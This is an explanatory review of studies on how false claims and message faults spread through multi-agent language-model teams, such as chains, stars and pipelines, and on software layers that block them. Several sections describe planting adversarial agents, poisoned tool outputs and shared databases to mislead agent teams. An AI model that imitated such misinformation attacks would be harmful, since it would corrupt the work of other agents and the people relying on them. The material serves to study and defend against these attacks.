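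Yu and colleagues moved the faulty agent within a network, and neither its centrality nor the share of false messages explains the results. On commonsense questions, the star's final score was 53.5 with the faulty agent at the hub and 55.5 with it on the ring, where only three normal agents receive its messages directly. The tree scored 57.5 with the faulty agent at the root and 58.0 with it one step below. The chain's score rose from 65.4 to 67.5 when the faulty agent moved from the end to the second place, where two agents receive its messages. Several scores for the new positions are impossible with 127 questions and three runs, so the samples probably differed. Still, these results don't suggest that a better-placed faulty agent does much more damage.

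A network doesn't need sparse connections to contain errors. With one faulty agent on facts, a six-agent layered network ended at 85.2 and a nine-agent grid at 85.6, both slightly above the chain. A star with two centres ended at 81.2, more than 14 points above the star with one centre. The second centre may help because it gives the other agents a well-connected source that isn't faulty.

### Why arithmetic gives a different ranking

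On arithmetic, the fully connected team scored highest with one faulty agent, 2.1 points ahead of the chain, but it was already 1.8 points ahead with no faulty agents. Its performance dropped by 3.5 points and the chain's by 3.9. The drops across all five networks ranged from 3.5 to 4.9 points, a difference of about one and a half of the 113 problems. The fully connected team was therefore better at arithmetic but hardly any better at resisting the faulty agent. With two faulty agents, the chain was 9 points ahead of it.

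Runs without a faulty agent help explain why the task matters. In all five networks, exchanging messages raised accuracy on arithmetic and slightly lowered it on facts. Agents already judged about 94% of the factual statements correctly, so they had little to learn from their neighbours, and links mostly exposed them to false claims. On arithmetic, links also let agents see each other's solutions, some of which corrected mistakes.

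Both effects appeared in one set of runs. In the fully connected team with one faulty agent, accuracy on arithmetic rose from 87.1 to 89.6 by the third turn, as high as without the faulty agent, then fell to 85.8. On facts, the same team's accuracy fell in every turn.

Yu and colleagues stress that complex reasoning held up better than simple knowledge, which they had not expected. Averaged over the five networks, accuracy fell by 18.2% of its starting value on facts, 7.4% on common sense and 3.2% on arithmetic. A plausible reason is that an agent can redo a calculation and see that a claimed result is wrong. A complaint that a true sentence misleads by omission is harder to refute, and someone can make it about almost any sentence.

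### What changed between the two versions

The main results are the same in both versions of the paper, but Yu and colleagues drew different conclusions from them. In the abstract of the first version, they write that networks are safer when the agents are farther from the faulty one on average. The discussion section says that a smaller distance is safer, but its example fits the abstract. The published version drops the claim and moves the static measures to an appendix.

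The published abstract instead claims that larger systems are more vulnerable. The evidence is a test on facts in which Yu and colleagues added normal agents to a network with one faulty agent. They report that the star's accuracy fell steadily as the team grew, from 75.03 to 74.88 to 71.1. But 75.03 is the tree's score in their main table, where the star with five normal agents has 66.80. Elsewhere they call 74.88 the star's peak, which makes sense only if the first figure was lower. The tree's series has the same problem, since it begins with the cycle's score. With the figures from the main table, the star goes from 66.8 to 74.9 to 71.1 and the tree from 75.0 to 83.9 to 82.6. In both networks, the two larger teams were more accurate than the original one, and only the last addition lowered accuracy.

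The first version includes a lemma, with a proof, that an attack can never improve a network's performance. The proof assumes that misleading information reduces performance. The published version presents the same statement as a principle and omits the proof. The statement can be false for teams that divide up the work, since some of the frameworks that Huang and colleagues tested scored higher with a planted error.

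The published version also tests other models, and the exact figures only partly carry over to them. Six copies of Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, scored 76% to 79% on facts at the start. After ten turns with one faulty agent, their accuracy had fallen to 28.6% in the chain, 18.9% in the fully connected team and 9.4% in the star. The chain was again the safest and the star the worst. But even the chain of Claude agents ended far below the worst GPT-4o-mini network, so the choice of model mattered more than the choice of network.

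The models also differed when the faulty agent defended a stereotype, such as that parents who don't discipline their children are failures. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agents rejected the stereotype almost every time in every network. In their tests with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, accuracy fell from about 96% to about 70% in the chain, the tree and the fully connected team alike.

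### What identical agents leave out

NetSafe avoids the main weakness of comparing whole frameworks by using the same normal agents throughout and varying only the links and the faulty agent's place in the network. The 17-point gap between the chain and the star on facts therefore can't come from a compiler, better prompts or a differently worded role.

A drawback of NetSafe's design is that its agents hardly depend on each other. Each one answers the whole question before it reads any message, so an agent at the far end of the chain can ignore its neighbour and still have an answer. In MetaGPT's chain, the test engineer has no program to test unless the code engineer writes one. Isolation therefore protects NetSafe's agents from a false claim, but in Huang and colleagues' chains it kept later agents from getting a second version of the work. This is probably the main reason the two studies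 rank chains at opposite ends.

NetSafe's agents also have no tools. They can't look up a disputed fact or run a program, so they can only answer one argument with another. The team doesn't give a final answer either. The score is an average over the normal agents, so it doesn't show how accurate the team would be if a vote or a judge chose the final answer. The star's 66.8% on facts could mean that all five normal agents were wrong on the same third of the statements, in which case a majority vote would also score about 67%. It could also mean that one or two of the five were wrong on every statement, in which case a majority vote would always be right.

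### Networks with a shared job to do

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used a meeting-scheduling task in which agents do depend on each other. The agents, which ran on GPT-4.1-mini, first discussed their availability and preferences over several rounds, and then each fixed its own part of the schedule. The team's result was the sum of the agents' rewards. Some agents were adversaries that kept repeating the same false claim about one colleague, for instance that the colleague was away on a trip all week.

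The researchers varied the number of adversaries in six kinds of network: a chain, a star, a fully connected team and three random networks. In one random network a few agents had most of the links, in another most links were local with a few shortcuts, and in the third the links were placed purely by chance. In most of the six, belief in the false claim grew roughly in proportion to the number of adversaries. Nakamura and colleagues attribute this to agents' tendency to believe what they hear from many sides. In NetSafe, the effect of a second faulty agent depended much more on the network. On facts, adding a second faulty agent raised the performance drop from 13.1 to 35.0 points in the fully connected team, but only from 9.5 to 12.3 in the chain.

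The joint scheduling result suffered less than the accuracy of the agents' beliefs. This is unsurprising if the false claim concerns one person, because it can spoil only that person's meetings. When each adversary lied about a different colleague, the individual claims spread less, but the joint result suffered more. So a team in which every agent believes one falsehood can get a better result than one in which a few agents believe several.

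*Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) includes tools and a final decider, which NetSafe also lacks. Li and colleagues built MisinfoTask, a set of 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but wrong arguments. A planning agent divides up the work and lays out the network. The other agents then choose whom to write to, and a conclusion agent turns their discussion into an answer. The researchers planted the wrong arguments in one agent's instructions, in one agent's tool, or in a database that all the agents search.

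A language model acted as judge and scored, from 0 to 10, how far the final answer served the aim of the false arguments. The score rose from 1.28 without planted misinformation to about 4.71 with it. The share of tasks completed successfully fell from 87.5% to 67.7%, even though the conclusion agent was not itself a target. Without a defence, the misinformation also influenced the agents more from round to round.

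These figures can't be used to rank the networks, because the planning agent chose the network for each task. Misinformation in the shared database reaches agents without any message from another agent, so changing which agents write to each other can't keep it out. In attacks on four different models, the teams completed 69.5% of tasks on average when the false arguments were in the database and 67.6% when they were in one agent's instructions.

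## Tracking one false claim from agent to agent

Scores like these measure how much misinformation harms a team, but not how it spreads. Xie and colleagues traced a single false claim by planting it in one agent and checking at each step whether the other agents had adopted it. They also fitted a formula from epidemiology to the spread and used it to derive a test of whether a claim will spread. In most of their teams, the claim reached every member, including the reviewer. The formula reproduces much of the spread, but the test gives the wrong answer for a one-way chain, which is about the simplest team structure.

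### One outdated notice in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues planted the false claim, the outdated notice about a moved data source, in the first agent of six frameworks, two for each structure. Huang and colleagues also studied MetaGPT and Camel, but here MetaGPT had four agents and Camel had three.

| Framework | Structure | Agents | What the later agents read | Final adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
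| LangChain | chain | 4 | all earlier output | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | chain | 4 | several earlier documents | 100% |
| LangGraph | star | 4 | a shared record that the supervisor updates | 100% |
| CrewAI | star | 4 | the manager's directives | 100% |
| AutoGen | fully connected | 3 | the whole group chat | 100% |
| Camel | fully connected | 3 | the whole dialogue | 100% |

At each step, the researchers recorded whether each agent had adopted the false claim. Coverage is the share of agents that have adopted it. The researchers define false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for a chosen number of rounds, so a brief peak does not count.

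In five frameworks, every agent had adopted the notice by the end of every run. In LangChain, final adoption had a standard deviation of 22.1 points across runs, so adoption ended well short of 100% in some of them.

The claim moved along the chains one agent at a time. In the stars, coverage jumped once the hub had adopted the claim, because all the workers read the hub. The two fully connected teams reached full adoption within three steps, but their structure may not be the reason. Each had only three agents, who spoke one at a time, so full adoption could hardly have come sooner, and a chain of three agents might have been just as fast.

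All six teams included a reviewer or a tester, so in five of them the agent whose job was to check the work adopted the claim too. Reviewers can help, since an added inspector recovered most of the lost score in one of Huang and colleagues' programming teams, but that inspector could find bugs by reading the program. An outdated notice about a data source looks like any other project detail, and nothing in the set-up seems to have given the later agents a source that contradicted it. The 100% adoption may therefore show that the agents had no way to check the notice, rather than that they failed to use one they had.

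Logging adoption from messages can also miss some influence. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), some agents in a chain read a small, coordinated set of real comments from the social network Threads. The comments shifted the judgment of the agent that read them, and part of the shift persisted through two handoffs even when later agents could not see the comments. Yet the agents almost never restated the comments' claims. Xie and colleagues define adoption to include silently relying on a claim, but they identified it in their logs by following the planted notice. They acknowledge that a yes-or-no record can miss an agent that only partly absorbs a false premise.

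### How the claim passes from one agent to the next

The formula needs two numbers. The transmission probability β is the chance that an agent adopts the claim in one round from one neighbour that has adopted it. The recovery rate δ is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim drops it in one round, whether by forgetting, checking or correcting itself.

Take an agent *i* that has not adopted the claim. A neighbour *j* has adopted it with probability sⱼ and then gets one attempt per round to pass it on, so it succeeds with probability βsⱼ and fails with probability 1 − βsⱼ. If the attempts are independent, the probability that all of them fail is the product of the separate probabilities. The probability that at least one succeeds is 1 minus that product. Adding the agents that already hold the claim and do not drop it gives the update rule:

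sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − β sⱼ(t))]

The product runs over all agents that *i* hears. With β at 0.37, an agent adopts the claim with probability 37% if it hears one adopter, 60% if it hears two, and 84% if it hears four. Each additional adopter raises this probability, but by less than the one before.

Five fully connected agents make a good worked example. Xie and colleagues fitted β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025 to such a team. At the start, one agent has adopted the claim and coverage is 20%. After one round, that agent still holds the claim with probability 0.975, and each of the other four has taken it up with probability 0.37. Coverage is

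(0.975 + 4 × 0.37) / 5 = 0.491.

In the next round, the probability that each of the four has already adopted the claim and still holds it is 0.975 × 0.37 = 0.361. An agent that has not yet adopted the claim, which has probability 0.63, now hears it almost certainly from one agent and possibly from three others, and adopts it with probability 0.589. Each of the four therefore holds the claim with probability 0.361 + 0.63 × 0.589 = 0.732, and coverage is about 78%. Coverage rises to 92% and then 96% over the following two rounds.

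Recovery has almost no effect at these values. If δ were ten times as large, at 0.25, coverage would be 45% after one round and 63% after two, and would level off at about 74%. So the outcome depends a good deal on whether δ is close to zero for false claims, which is doubtful for reasons given below.

### The test for early growth

While few agents have adopted the claim, the rule becomes simpler. All the probabilities are small, so two neighbours rarely succeed at once and the chance of adoption is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities. Almost every agent can still be persuaded, so the factor 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. What remains is

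sᵢ(t+1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t).

The network affects the growth of this sum only through the spectral radius ρ(A), where A is the matrix of zeros and ones that records which agents hear which. To see what ρ(A) measures, suppose one agent starts with a token. In every round, each agent receives as many new tokens as its neighbours held in the round before, and the old tokens disappear. In a fully connected team of five, each token produces four new ones, so the total quadruples every round and ρ(A) is 4. In a star with four workers, a token at the hub becomes one token at each worker, and those four become four at the hub. The total quadruples every two rounds, or doubles per round on average, so ρ(A) is 2.

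Each round then multiplies early coverage by about (1 − δ) + βρ(A). The claim grows if this factor is greater than 1, that is, if

βρ(A) > δ.

In the worked example, coverage grew by a factor of 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455 in the first round, from 20% to 49.1%. Another round at the same rate would bring coverage above 100%, so by then the full rule must replace the simplified version.

The next table lists the spectral radius calculated from each network's shape beside the values that Xie and colleagues fitted to teams of five.

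| Structure | ρ(A) | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Is βρ(A) greater than δ? | Final coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | yes | 98.2% |
| Star | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | yes | 100% |
| Chain with some return links | 0 to 1.73 | 0.85 | 0.020 | yes, if there is any return link | 82.3% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | no | 92.0% |

In the one-way chain, the token moves along by one agent each round and vanishes after the last agent. No tokens are left after five rounds, so ρ(A) is zero. The appendix confirms that the researchers' chain had four arrows, all pointing forward. By the test, a claim in this chain should fade from the start, however persuasive it is, but it reached 92% of the agents.

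The full rule does much better. With the fitted values and the claim planted in the first agent, it gives coverage of 38%, 57%, 75% and 93% over four rounds. The mistake is therefore in using the spectral radius for a chain. A spectral radius above zero requires a loop, a route by which a claim can return to an agent that has already passed it on, and the test checks whether the claim can keep growing indefinitely along such loops. A chain has no loops, but the claim still reaches about one more agent per round until the chain ends, which is enough to reach nearly all five agents. The test is right about the very long run, because the first agent receives no messages and can only lose the claim. At the fitted recovery rate, however, that agent would take about 138 rounds to have an even chance of having dropped it.

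The two chain frameworks have the same problem. Their later agents read several earlier outputs instead of just the last one, but they send no messages back to earlier agents, so ρ(A) is still zero. Adoption was 100% in MetaGPT and 89.2% in LangChain.

Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, derive a similar threshold from a more detailed model, which separates agents that have only received a claim from those that repeat it and those that have rejected it. They state that the threshold requires irreducibility, meaning that every agent can reach every other by following the arrows. A one-way chain, or pipeline, fails this condition because its last agent can reach nobody, so the threshold doesn't cover this very common design for teams of agents.

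The condition βρ(A) > δ also holds for almost every other team, because when δ is close to zero, any network with a loop passes the threshold. Xie and colleagues refitted the formula to LangGraph and AutoGen teams with a protective layer that checked messages. Under the strictest setting, coverage ended at 4% in LangGraph and 8% in AutoGen, compared with 80% and 76% without protection. βρ(A) still exceeded δ in all four cases, by 0.07 and 0.15 with the layer and by 0.65 and 0.68 without it. The size of the margin does separate the protected teams from the unprotected ones, because a margin of 0.07 means growth of only 7% per step at the start. But the condition was met both where the claim took over the team and where it hardly spread. The researchers call their risk ratio a heuristic for early analysis and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor.

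In a small team, even an accurate threshold would not cleanly separate claims that spread from claims that die out. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents and counted an outbreak whenever at least seven of them adopted the claim. Outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs with a growth factor of 0.64, well below the threshold of 1, and in 19.6% of runs with a factor of 1.20. So even above the threshold, where the model predicted growth on average, about four out of five claims died out early.

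### What the fitted values measure

To fit the formula and get the values in the table, Xie and colleagues planted a random, meaningless codeword instead of a false claim. They counted an agent as having adopted it if the exact codeword appeared in the agent's output. They ran each five-agent network twenty times, for five rounds each time. Using a codeword makes adoption easy to detect, but β then measures how often agents copy a string from their neighbours. An agent has no reason to correct a string that is neither true nor false, so the near-zero δ may be a poor measure of how often agents recover from a mistake.

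The counting rule pushed δ down further. Once all five agents had adopted the codeword, the researchers recorded full adoption for all remaining rounds, so later drops did not show up in the data. They also started the fit with every agent at the team's average adoption after the first round, although the runs started from one agent. This averaging removes the information about where the claim is, and a claim at the start of a chain behaves very differently from one at the end.

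They did a second fit on real logs of false claims that, unlike the codeword, had a meaning. This fit was much looser, with a mean squared error of 0.029, or a typical miss of about 17 points of coverage, compared with about 3 points for the codeword in the star and the one-way chain. The estimated recovery rate, the share of adopters that recover per step, stayed between 0 and 0.02, but the refit for the protective layer gave higher rates for two of the same frameworks without protection, 0.08 for LangGraph and 0.10 for AutoGen.

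The transmission probability β also changes with team structure, falling from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the fully connected team. It is meant to describe how susceptible the agents are, with the network's effect contained in A. Perhaps an agent that reads four messages pays less attention to each than an agent that reads one. Niu and colleagues prove that extra links do not change the growth factor if every sender's influence is divided evenly among its recipients. Xie and colleagues' values lie between that case and a fixed β per link.

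In their own experiment, Niu and colleagues found that an agent with a false claim converted, on average, one third of its neighbours in the first step in all three networks they tested. They ran six copies of the model grok-4.3 on 36 invented yes-or-no tasks, connected in a ring, in a network where each agent had four neighbours, or in a fully connected team. The agent converted an average of 0.667 of its two neighbours in the ring, 1.333 of four in the second network, and 1.667 of five in the fully connected team.

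The claim's later spread fits the update rule less well. On 12 of the tasks, the researchers let the claim run its full course, and by the end 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in each of the two denser networks had accepted it. In the fully connected team, the share had not grown since the first step. If converted agents could persuade the rest in later rounds, a β of one third and no recovery would give 72% after the second round. The gap probably arises because copies of one model tend to react alike, so an agent that has rejected the claim once will probably reject it again when another copy repeats it. The update rule instead treats each repetition as an independent chance to persuade. If so, it overstates the danger of repetition for claims that the model can recognize as false, but would still hold roughly for claims that the model accepts at once.

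Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, also uses a spectral radius to separate claims that grow from claims that fade. In his model, an agent is more likely to adopt a claim when the source is confident and less likely when the two agents disagree. Six agents running on different models answered factual questions over five rounds. Without a defence, he put the reproduction number, the average number of further adoptions per adoption, at 1.08. Xie and colleagues' corresponding ratio, βρ(A)/δ, is 59 for the fully connected team. The two numbers are defined slightly differently, but the gap is so large that it must mostly come from the tiny δ. In Jamshidi's experiment the unsupported claims were barely growing, and moderate checking would have been enough to make them fade. His defence, which combined checking with lower trust in unreliable agents, reduced the reproduction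 number to 0.81.

### Seeding the hub or a worker

The formula also predicts which agent is the most dangerous place for a claim to enter. In the two star frameworks, Xie and colleagues planted the notice either in the hub or in one of the workers and compared the resulting adoption:

| Framework | Claim planted in the hub | Claim planted in a worker | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 100% | 9.7% | 10.31 |
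| CrewAI | 100% | 15.9% | 6.29 |

The prediction ranks agents by eigenvector centrality, the same measure that tracked the damage in NetSafe. It always puts the hub of a star first, which is the correct order. But in a star with three workers, the hub's centrality is only 1.73 times that of a worker, while the measured gaps are six-fold and ten-fold.

The full update rule is even less accurate. With the β of 0.67 that the researchers fitted for stars, it predicts that a claim planted in one worker of a four-agent star will reach coverage of 42% after one round, 70% after two and 88% after three. In this calculation, the hub takes up a worker's claim as easily as a worker takes up the hub's, but actual hubs evidently do not. A supervisor receives workers' output as material to judge and combine, whereas a worker receives the supervisor's output as an instruction. Using one β for all links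 ignores this difference, which in a hierarchy or a star probably matters more than the number of links.

The researchers describe the supervisor in LangGraph as a cut-set, a point that everything has to pass. If the supervisor rejects a worker's claim, the claim has no other way to spread. In NetSafe's star, though, neighbouring workers could read each other directly, which probably explains why it lost about as much accuracy with the faulty agent on its ring as at its hub.

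The figures for workers need some caution. If the worker with the planted notice had relied on it in its own output, coverage in a team of four would have been at least 25%, but both figures are lower. That worker may often have ignored the notice or not had a turn, or the percentages may measure something other than coverage, such as the share of runs in which the claim took hold. A missed turn is plausible because a LangGraph worker acts only when the supervisor calls on it.

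The comparison also changes two things at once, because the hub both has the most links and gives the orders. Huang and colleagues' faulty product manager did more damage than a faulty coder even though it sat at the start of a chain, so authority seems to matter even without a central position. Planting the claim in a hub that only forwards messages and cannot assign work could separate the two effects.

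### Late corrections and bare claims

Xie and colleagues also argue that a false claim becomes harder to remove with time, because later work builds on it. A plan, a program and a set of tests may all assume the old data source, so a correction has to address all three. They call this consensus inertia. To measure it, they corrected the claim at different steps and counted the polluted rounds, or how much erroneous context the team had produced by then. The average was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

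These numbers show that a late correction has more material to undo, which is nearly true by definition, since a team that keeps working on a false premise keeps producing output based on it. To show that late corrections also fail more often, the researchers would have had to report how many corrections succeeded at each step and how much work it took to repair the rest. The count rose by only one between steps 4 and 6, so not every later step added polluted work.

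In a different series of tests, the false claim arrived in a message instead of an agent's instructions, and the researchers measured how often it appeared in the team's final product. The tasks were data analysis, mathematical problems and general-knowledge questions, with sixty runs for each combination of framework and task. When the researchers inserted the claim without any explanation or support, it almost never reached the final product in most combinations. The main exception was MetaGPT on mathematical problems, at 46.7%. Claims presented as authoritative spread far more.

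Taken together with the six-framework experiment, this suggests that the agent that first reads a claim is the team's best protection. An agent that meets a bare statement in a message usually ignores it. An agent that finds the same kind of statement in its own instructions treats it as part of the job and writes it into its output, where it looks to the next agent like a colleague's considered work. The six-framework experiment skipped the first barrier, so its 100% describes the spread of a claim that one agent has already accepted. It does not give the chance that a stray false statement will take over a team. (The two experiments also used different claims and different measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable.)

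The authoritative claims reached the final product in 98% to 100% of LangGraph runs but only 32% to 52% of CrewAI runs, depending on the task and the type of claim. Both frameworks are stars, with one central agent and three workers, and in both a claim planted in the central agent had reached every other agent. The researchers attribute the difference to how each framework routes and coordinates messages. A team's star structure alone is therefore a poor guide to how well it will resist such a claim.

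### Following claims in order to stop them

If errors spread through messages, software can intervene there without changing who talks to whom. Xie and colleagues built a software layer that splits each message into single statements and compares them with a record of statements it has already confirmed. The layer lets through statements that follow from the record. If a statement contradicts the record, the layer blocks the message and returns it to the sender with the evidence and a request to rewrite it. If a statement does neither, the layer either lets it through with a warning label or checks it against outside evidence, depending on the setting. If rewriting keeps failing, the layer removes the contradicted statement and sends the rest.

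The researchers tested the layer on MetaGPT, LangGraph and AutoGen, one framework for each structure. The final product was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the setting that used the fewest tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), and in 94% with the strictest of the three settings. When each agent only reviewed its own message before sending it, the figure was 32%. The strictest setting used about 57,600 tokens per safely completed task, the lowest-token setting used 21,200, and self-review used 12,700.

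The 89% is an average over frameworks and types of claim, and it includes the bare claims that mostly fail anyway. In LangGraph, the setting with the least overhead stopped one type of authoritative claim in only 58.3% of runs. So star-shaped teams were again the hardest case, perhaps because a single statement accepted by the hub reaches every worker.

A guard must keep the false claim out of the final product and still let the team finish its work. Two existing guards, which the researchers adapted for comparison, kept the claim out in 79% and 76% of runs, but the team delivered a usable and correct-looking product in only 11% and 16%. One guard replaced suspicious messages with a placeholder, and the other restricted which agent could act next. Both often stopped the work along with the claim. With the new layer, 88% to 93% of runs ended in a usable product without the claim.

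To find out which parts of the layer mattered, Xie and colleagues removed them one at a time under the strictest setting. Without any protection, 2.2% of runs stayed free of the claim. A layer that judged whole messages instead of single statements raised this to 40.0%, with very large variation between runs. Without the step that screens and verifies statements, the figure was 14.4%. A layer that detected false statements but could neither hold them back nor return them reached only 3.1%, although it used the most tokens of all the variants. This suggests that detecting a false claim helps little if the next agent still reads it.

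The layer can look things up, which the agents in the six-framework experiment seem to have been unable to do. For outside checks, it used a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, with GPT-4o-mini as a judge. In a real project, the record of where the data is now stored may itself be out of date, and the layer would then confirm the old notice and return the correction to its sender.

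## Errors passed down a pipeline: its length and the stage where the fault enters

In the one-way chains that Xie and colleagues tested, a false claim passed from one agent to the next and usually reached the end. A rule of thumb also predicts that longer chains fail more often. If each stage does its part correctly 90% of the time, five stages deliver a correct result only 0.9⁵ = 59% of the time. Measured pipelines sometimes do much better or much worse than this, depending mainly on whether a later agent can recover what an earlier one got wrong or failed to pass on.

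### What the multiplication leaves out

The rule assumes that no stage ever repairs an earlier error. Let *a* be the probability that a stage keeps correct work correct, and *r* the probability that it turns wrong work into correct work. If a share p(k) of the work is correct after stage *k*, the share after the next stage is

p(k+1) = a × p(k) + r × (1 − p(k)).

With *a* at 0.9 and *r* at zero, the calculation reduces to the rule of thumb, and the share is 59% after five stages and 35% after ten. If *r* is 0.35, the share is 79% after five stages and settles at r / (1 − a + r), or about 78%, however long the chain becomes. The calculation treats all stages as alike. It also assumes that an error is as easy to repair at the fifth stage as at the second, which is doubtful once a plan and a program have been built around it.

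### Two and three models in a row

*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The models were GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct.

The researchers measured hallucination, which means fluent statements that are false or lack support. They split each answer into single claims and compared every claim with a set of verified facts. A language model also judged each claim, and the final score blends the two results on a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better. The part based on verified facts is

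h = ((1 − s) + λψ) / (1 + λ),

where *s* is the claim's similarity to the closest verified fact, ψ its similarity to known patterns of hallucination, and λ the weight of those patterns.

This score is not the share of false claims, because the function for ψ returns 0.5 for a claim unrelated to any pattern, so even a perfectly supported claim can score well above zero. A true claim missing from the verified facts has a low *s* and scores badly, so an agent can improve its score by deleting true details.

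| Chain | Hallucination score, first agent | Hallucination score, last agent | Factual accuracy, first agent | Factual accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 0.795 | 0.790 |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 0.789 | 0.769 |

The hallucination score fell by more than a third along the longer chain, but factual accuracy also fell, and three agents ended slightly below the 0.792 scored by a single agent. A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than either, at 0.815. Accuracy varied far more by topic, from 0.906 on photosynthesis to 0.589 on black holes, than along the chain.

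Jamshidi and colleagues also propose a formula that resembles the rule of thumb. In it, each agent passes on a fraction 1 − *h* of the information it receives, where *h* is now the agent's hallucination score. With average scores of 0.42, 0.35 and 0.27 along the chain, 27% of the information should survive, but factual accuracy kept 97% of its starting value. Information and accuracy are different quantities, but losing nearly three quarters of the information should have reduced accuracy much more.

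### Corrected, copied and lost claims

To see why the two scores moved as they did, the researchers matched each claim with its closest counterpart in the next agent's answer and recorded what had happened to it:

| Fate of the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
| False claim corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| False claim kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| False claim weakened | 18.5% | 20.4% |
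| False claim made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Claim deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| Correct claim spoiled or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Claim changed into something else | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Correction was the most common outcome, at a rate close to the 35% used in the calculation above. Copying a false claim unchanged was the next most common at the first handoff. If surviving errors fare the same as other false claims at the second handoff, about a quarter of the first agent's errors remain in the third agent's answer in some form.

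The table has no row for correct claims that stayed correct, so it cannot show what share of the correct content the agents lost. Deleted claims may have been true or false. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the deletions and the spoiled claims. This is plausible because a reviser who is unsure about a detail can leave it out.

The models made all of these errors themselves. The design also includes chains with planted factual errors, but the researchers report no results for them, so the table can't show how often a planted error would persist. A planted error might be easier to spot, because the next model would not share the mistake, or harder, because the experimenter chose it to be plausible.

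### Whether length or the last model made the difference

The main runs can't separate the effect of chain length from the effect of the models, because each model seems to have had a fixed position in the chain. The first agents' scores in the two kinds of chain average 0.4176, which is exactly GPT-5.3's overall score, and the third agents' score exactly matches LLaMA-3's, so DeepSeek-V3 must have come second throughout.

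A test of all six orders of the three models separates them better:

| Last model | Final hallucination score | Final factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 0.263 and 0.271 | 0.772 and 0.769 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 and 0.304 | 0.776 and 0.781 |
| GPT-5.3 | 0.326 and 0.338 | 0.789 and 0.791 |

The result depended largely on the last model. GPT-5.3's score fell from about 0.418 as the first agent to about 0.33 as the last, after reading two earlier answers. That is a little more than half of the 0.15 drop in the main runs. Its accuracy was about 0.79 in both positions. The loss of correct content seems to come at least as much from how LLaMA-3 revises as from the number of agents.

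Mixing models also beat having one model revise its own answer, which scored 0.371. This fits the evidence that copies of a model share their mistakes, although the researchers don't specify how many rounds of revision the single model did.

They also planned chains of five and seven agents, to see whether the improvement levels off (saturation) or reverses (rebound), but report no numbers for these either. Their formula makes each score a fixed fraction α of the previous one, plus a constant. With α between 0 and 1, the improvement can level off but not reverse, and each gain must be smaller than the one before. But in the three-agent chains, the reported averages improve by 0.071 at the first handoff and 0.079 at the second. The formula also assumes that all agents behave alike, which is not true when each one runs on a different model.

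### Faults in the messages between stages

In these chains, every agent could answer the question from its own knowledge. Zhou and colleagues instead studied pipelines in which later agents depend on information that only an earlier agent collects. A Planner sends a request to a Worker, which uses tools and sends its evidence to a Verifier. A Decision agent then gives the result. Only the messages between the agents are faulty.

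The fault classification draws on 31 standards and studies. It separates the cause in the network from what the receiving agent sees, because the same cause can look different from run to run. A fixed delay appeared as a late message in 58.3% of runs and as a timeout in 41.7%. A receiving agent can find a message late, missing, altered in meaning, incomplete, repeated, out of date, or in the wrong format.

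Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues (2026), in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering*, measured how a delay alone affects running time by holding back one planner's message for one second. On average, a two-agent demonstration team finished about 1.3 seconds later, while ChatDev, a larger team with design, coding and testing phases, finished 59 seconds later. ChatDev's median slowdown was only 6.6 seconds, so a few very slow runs dominate the average, and some of the slowdown may be ordinary variation between runs.

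Zhou and colleagues ran 100 tasks in web navigation, software repair and office work, on three models and in three kinds of team. They matched every faulted run with a clean run of the same task, model and team, in which messages passed through the same software unchanged. They tested missing, incomplete, altered, outdated and timed-out messages at the last handoff, and a missing request at the start of the work.

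The pipeline completed 3.3% of the faulted runs, and a fault broke about 97% of the tasks it solved in the clean run. So the pipeline almost never recovered from a single fault, as the rule of thumb assumes, whereas agents in *Hallucination Cascade* corrected about a third of the errors they received.

The hierarchy did no better, at 3.2%. Its supervisor has only one worker, so it cannot compare two versions of the work. This weakness would be expected if Huang and colleagues' hierarchies did well because several agents did the same job. The "flat" team, the pipeline with a direct link from the Worker to the Decision agent, completed 53.0%.

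Strict scoring accounts for part of the damage. For some tasks, a run counts as successful only if the expected evidence also arrives. In one run on a Reddit-like site, the final answer matched the expected one and would have satisfied a user who wanted only the answer, but the run failed because the message to the Verifier lacked three required fields.

### Which stage is most sensitive

Zhou and colleagues compared the effects of losing a message at three points: the request to the Worker, the observation a tool returns, and the evidence the Worker passes on. The next table shows the pipeline's success rates on website administration tasks, counting only tasks it solved in the clean run.

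| Model | Request lost | Observation lost | Evidence lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2% | 35.4% | 0.0% |

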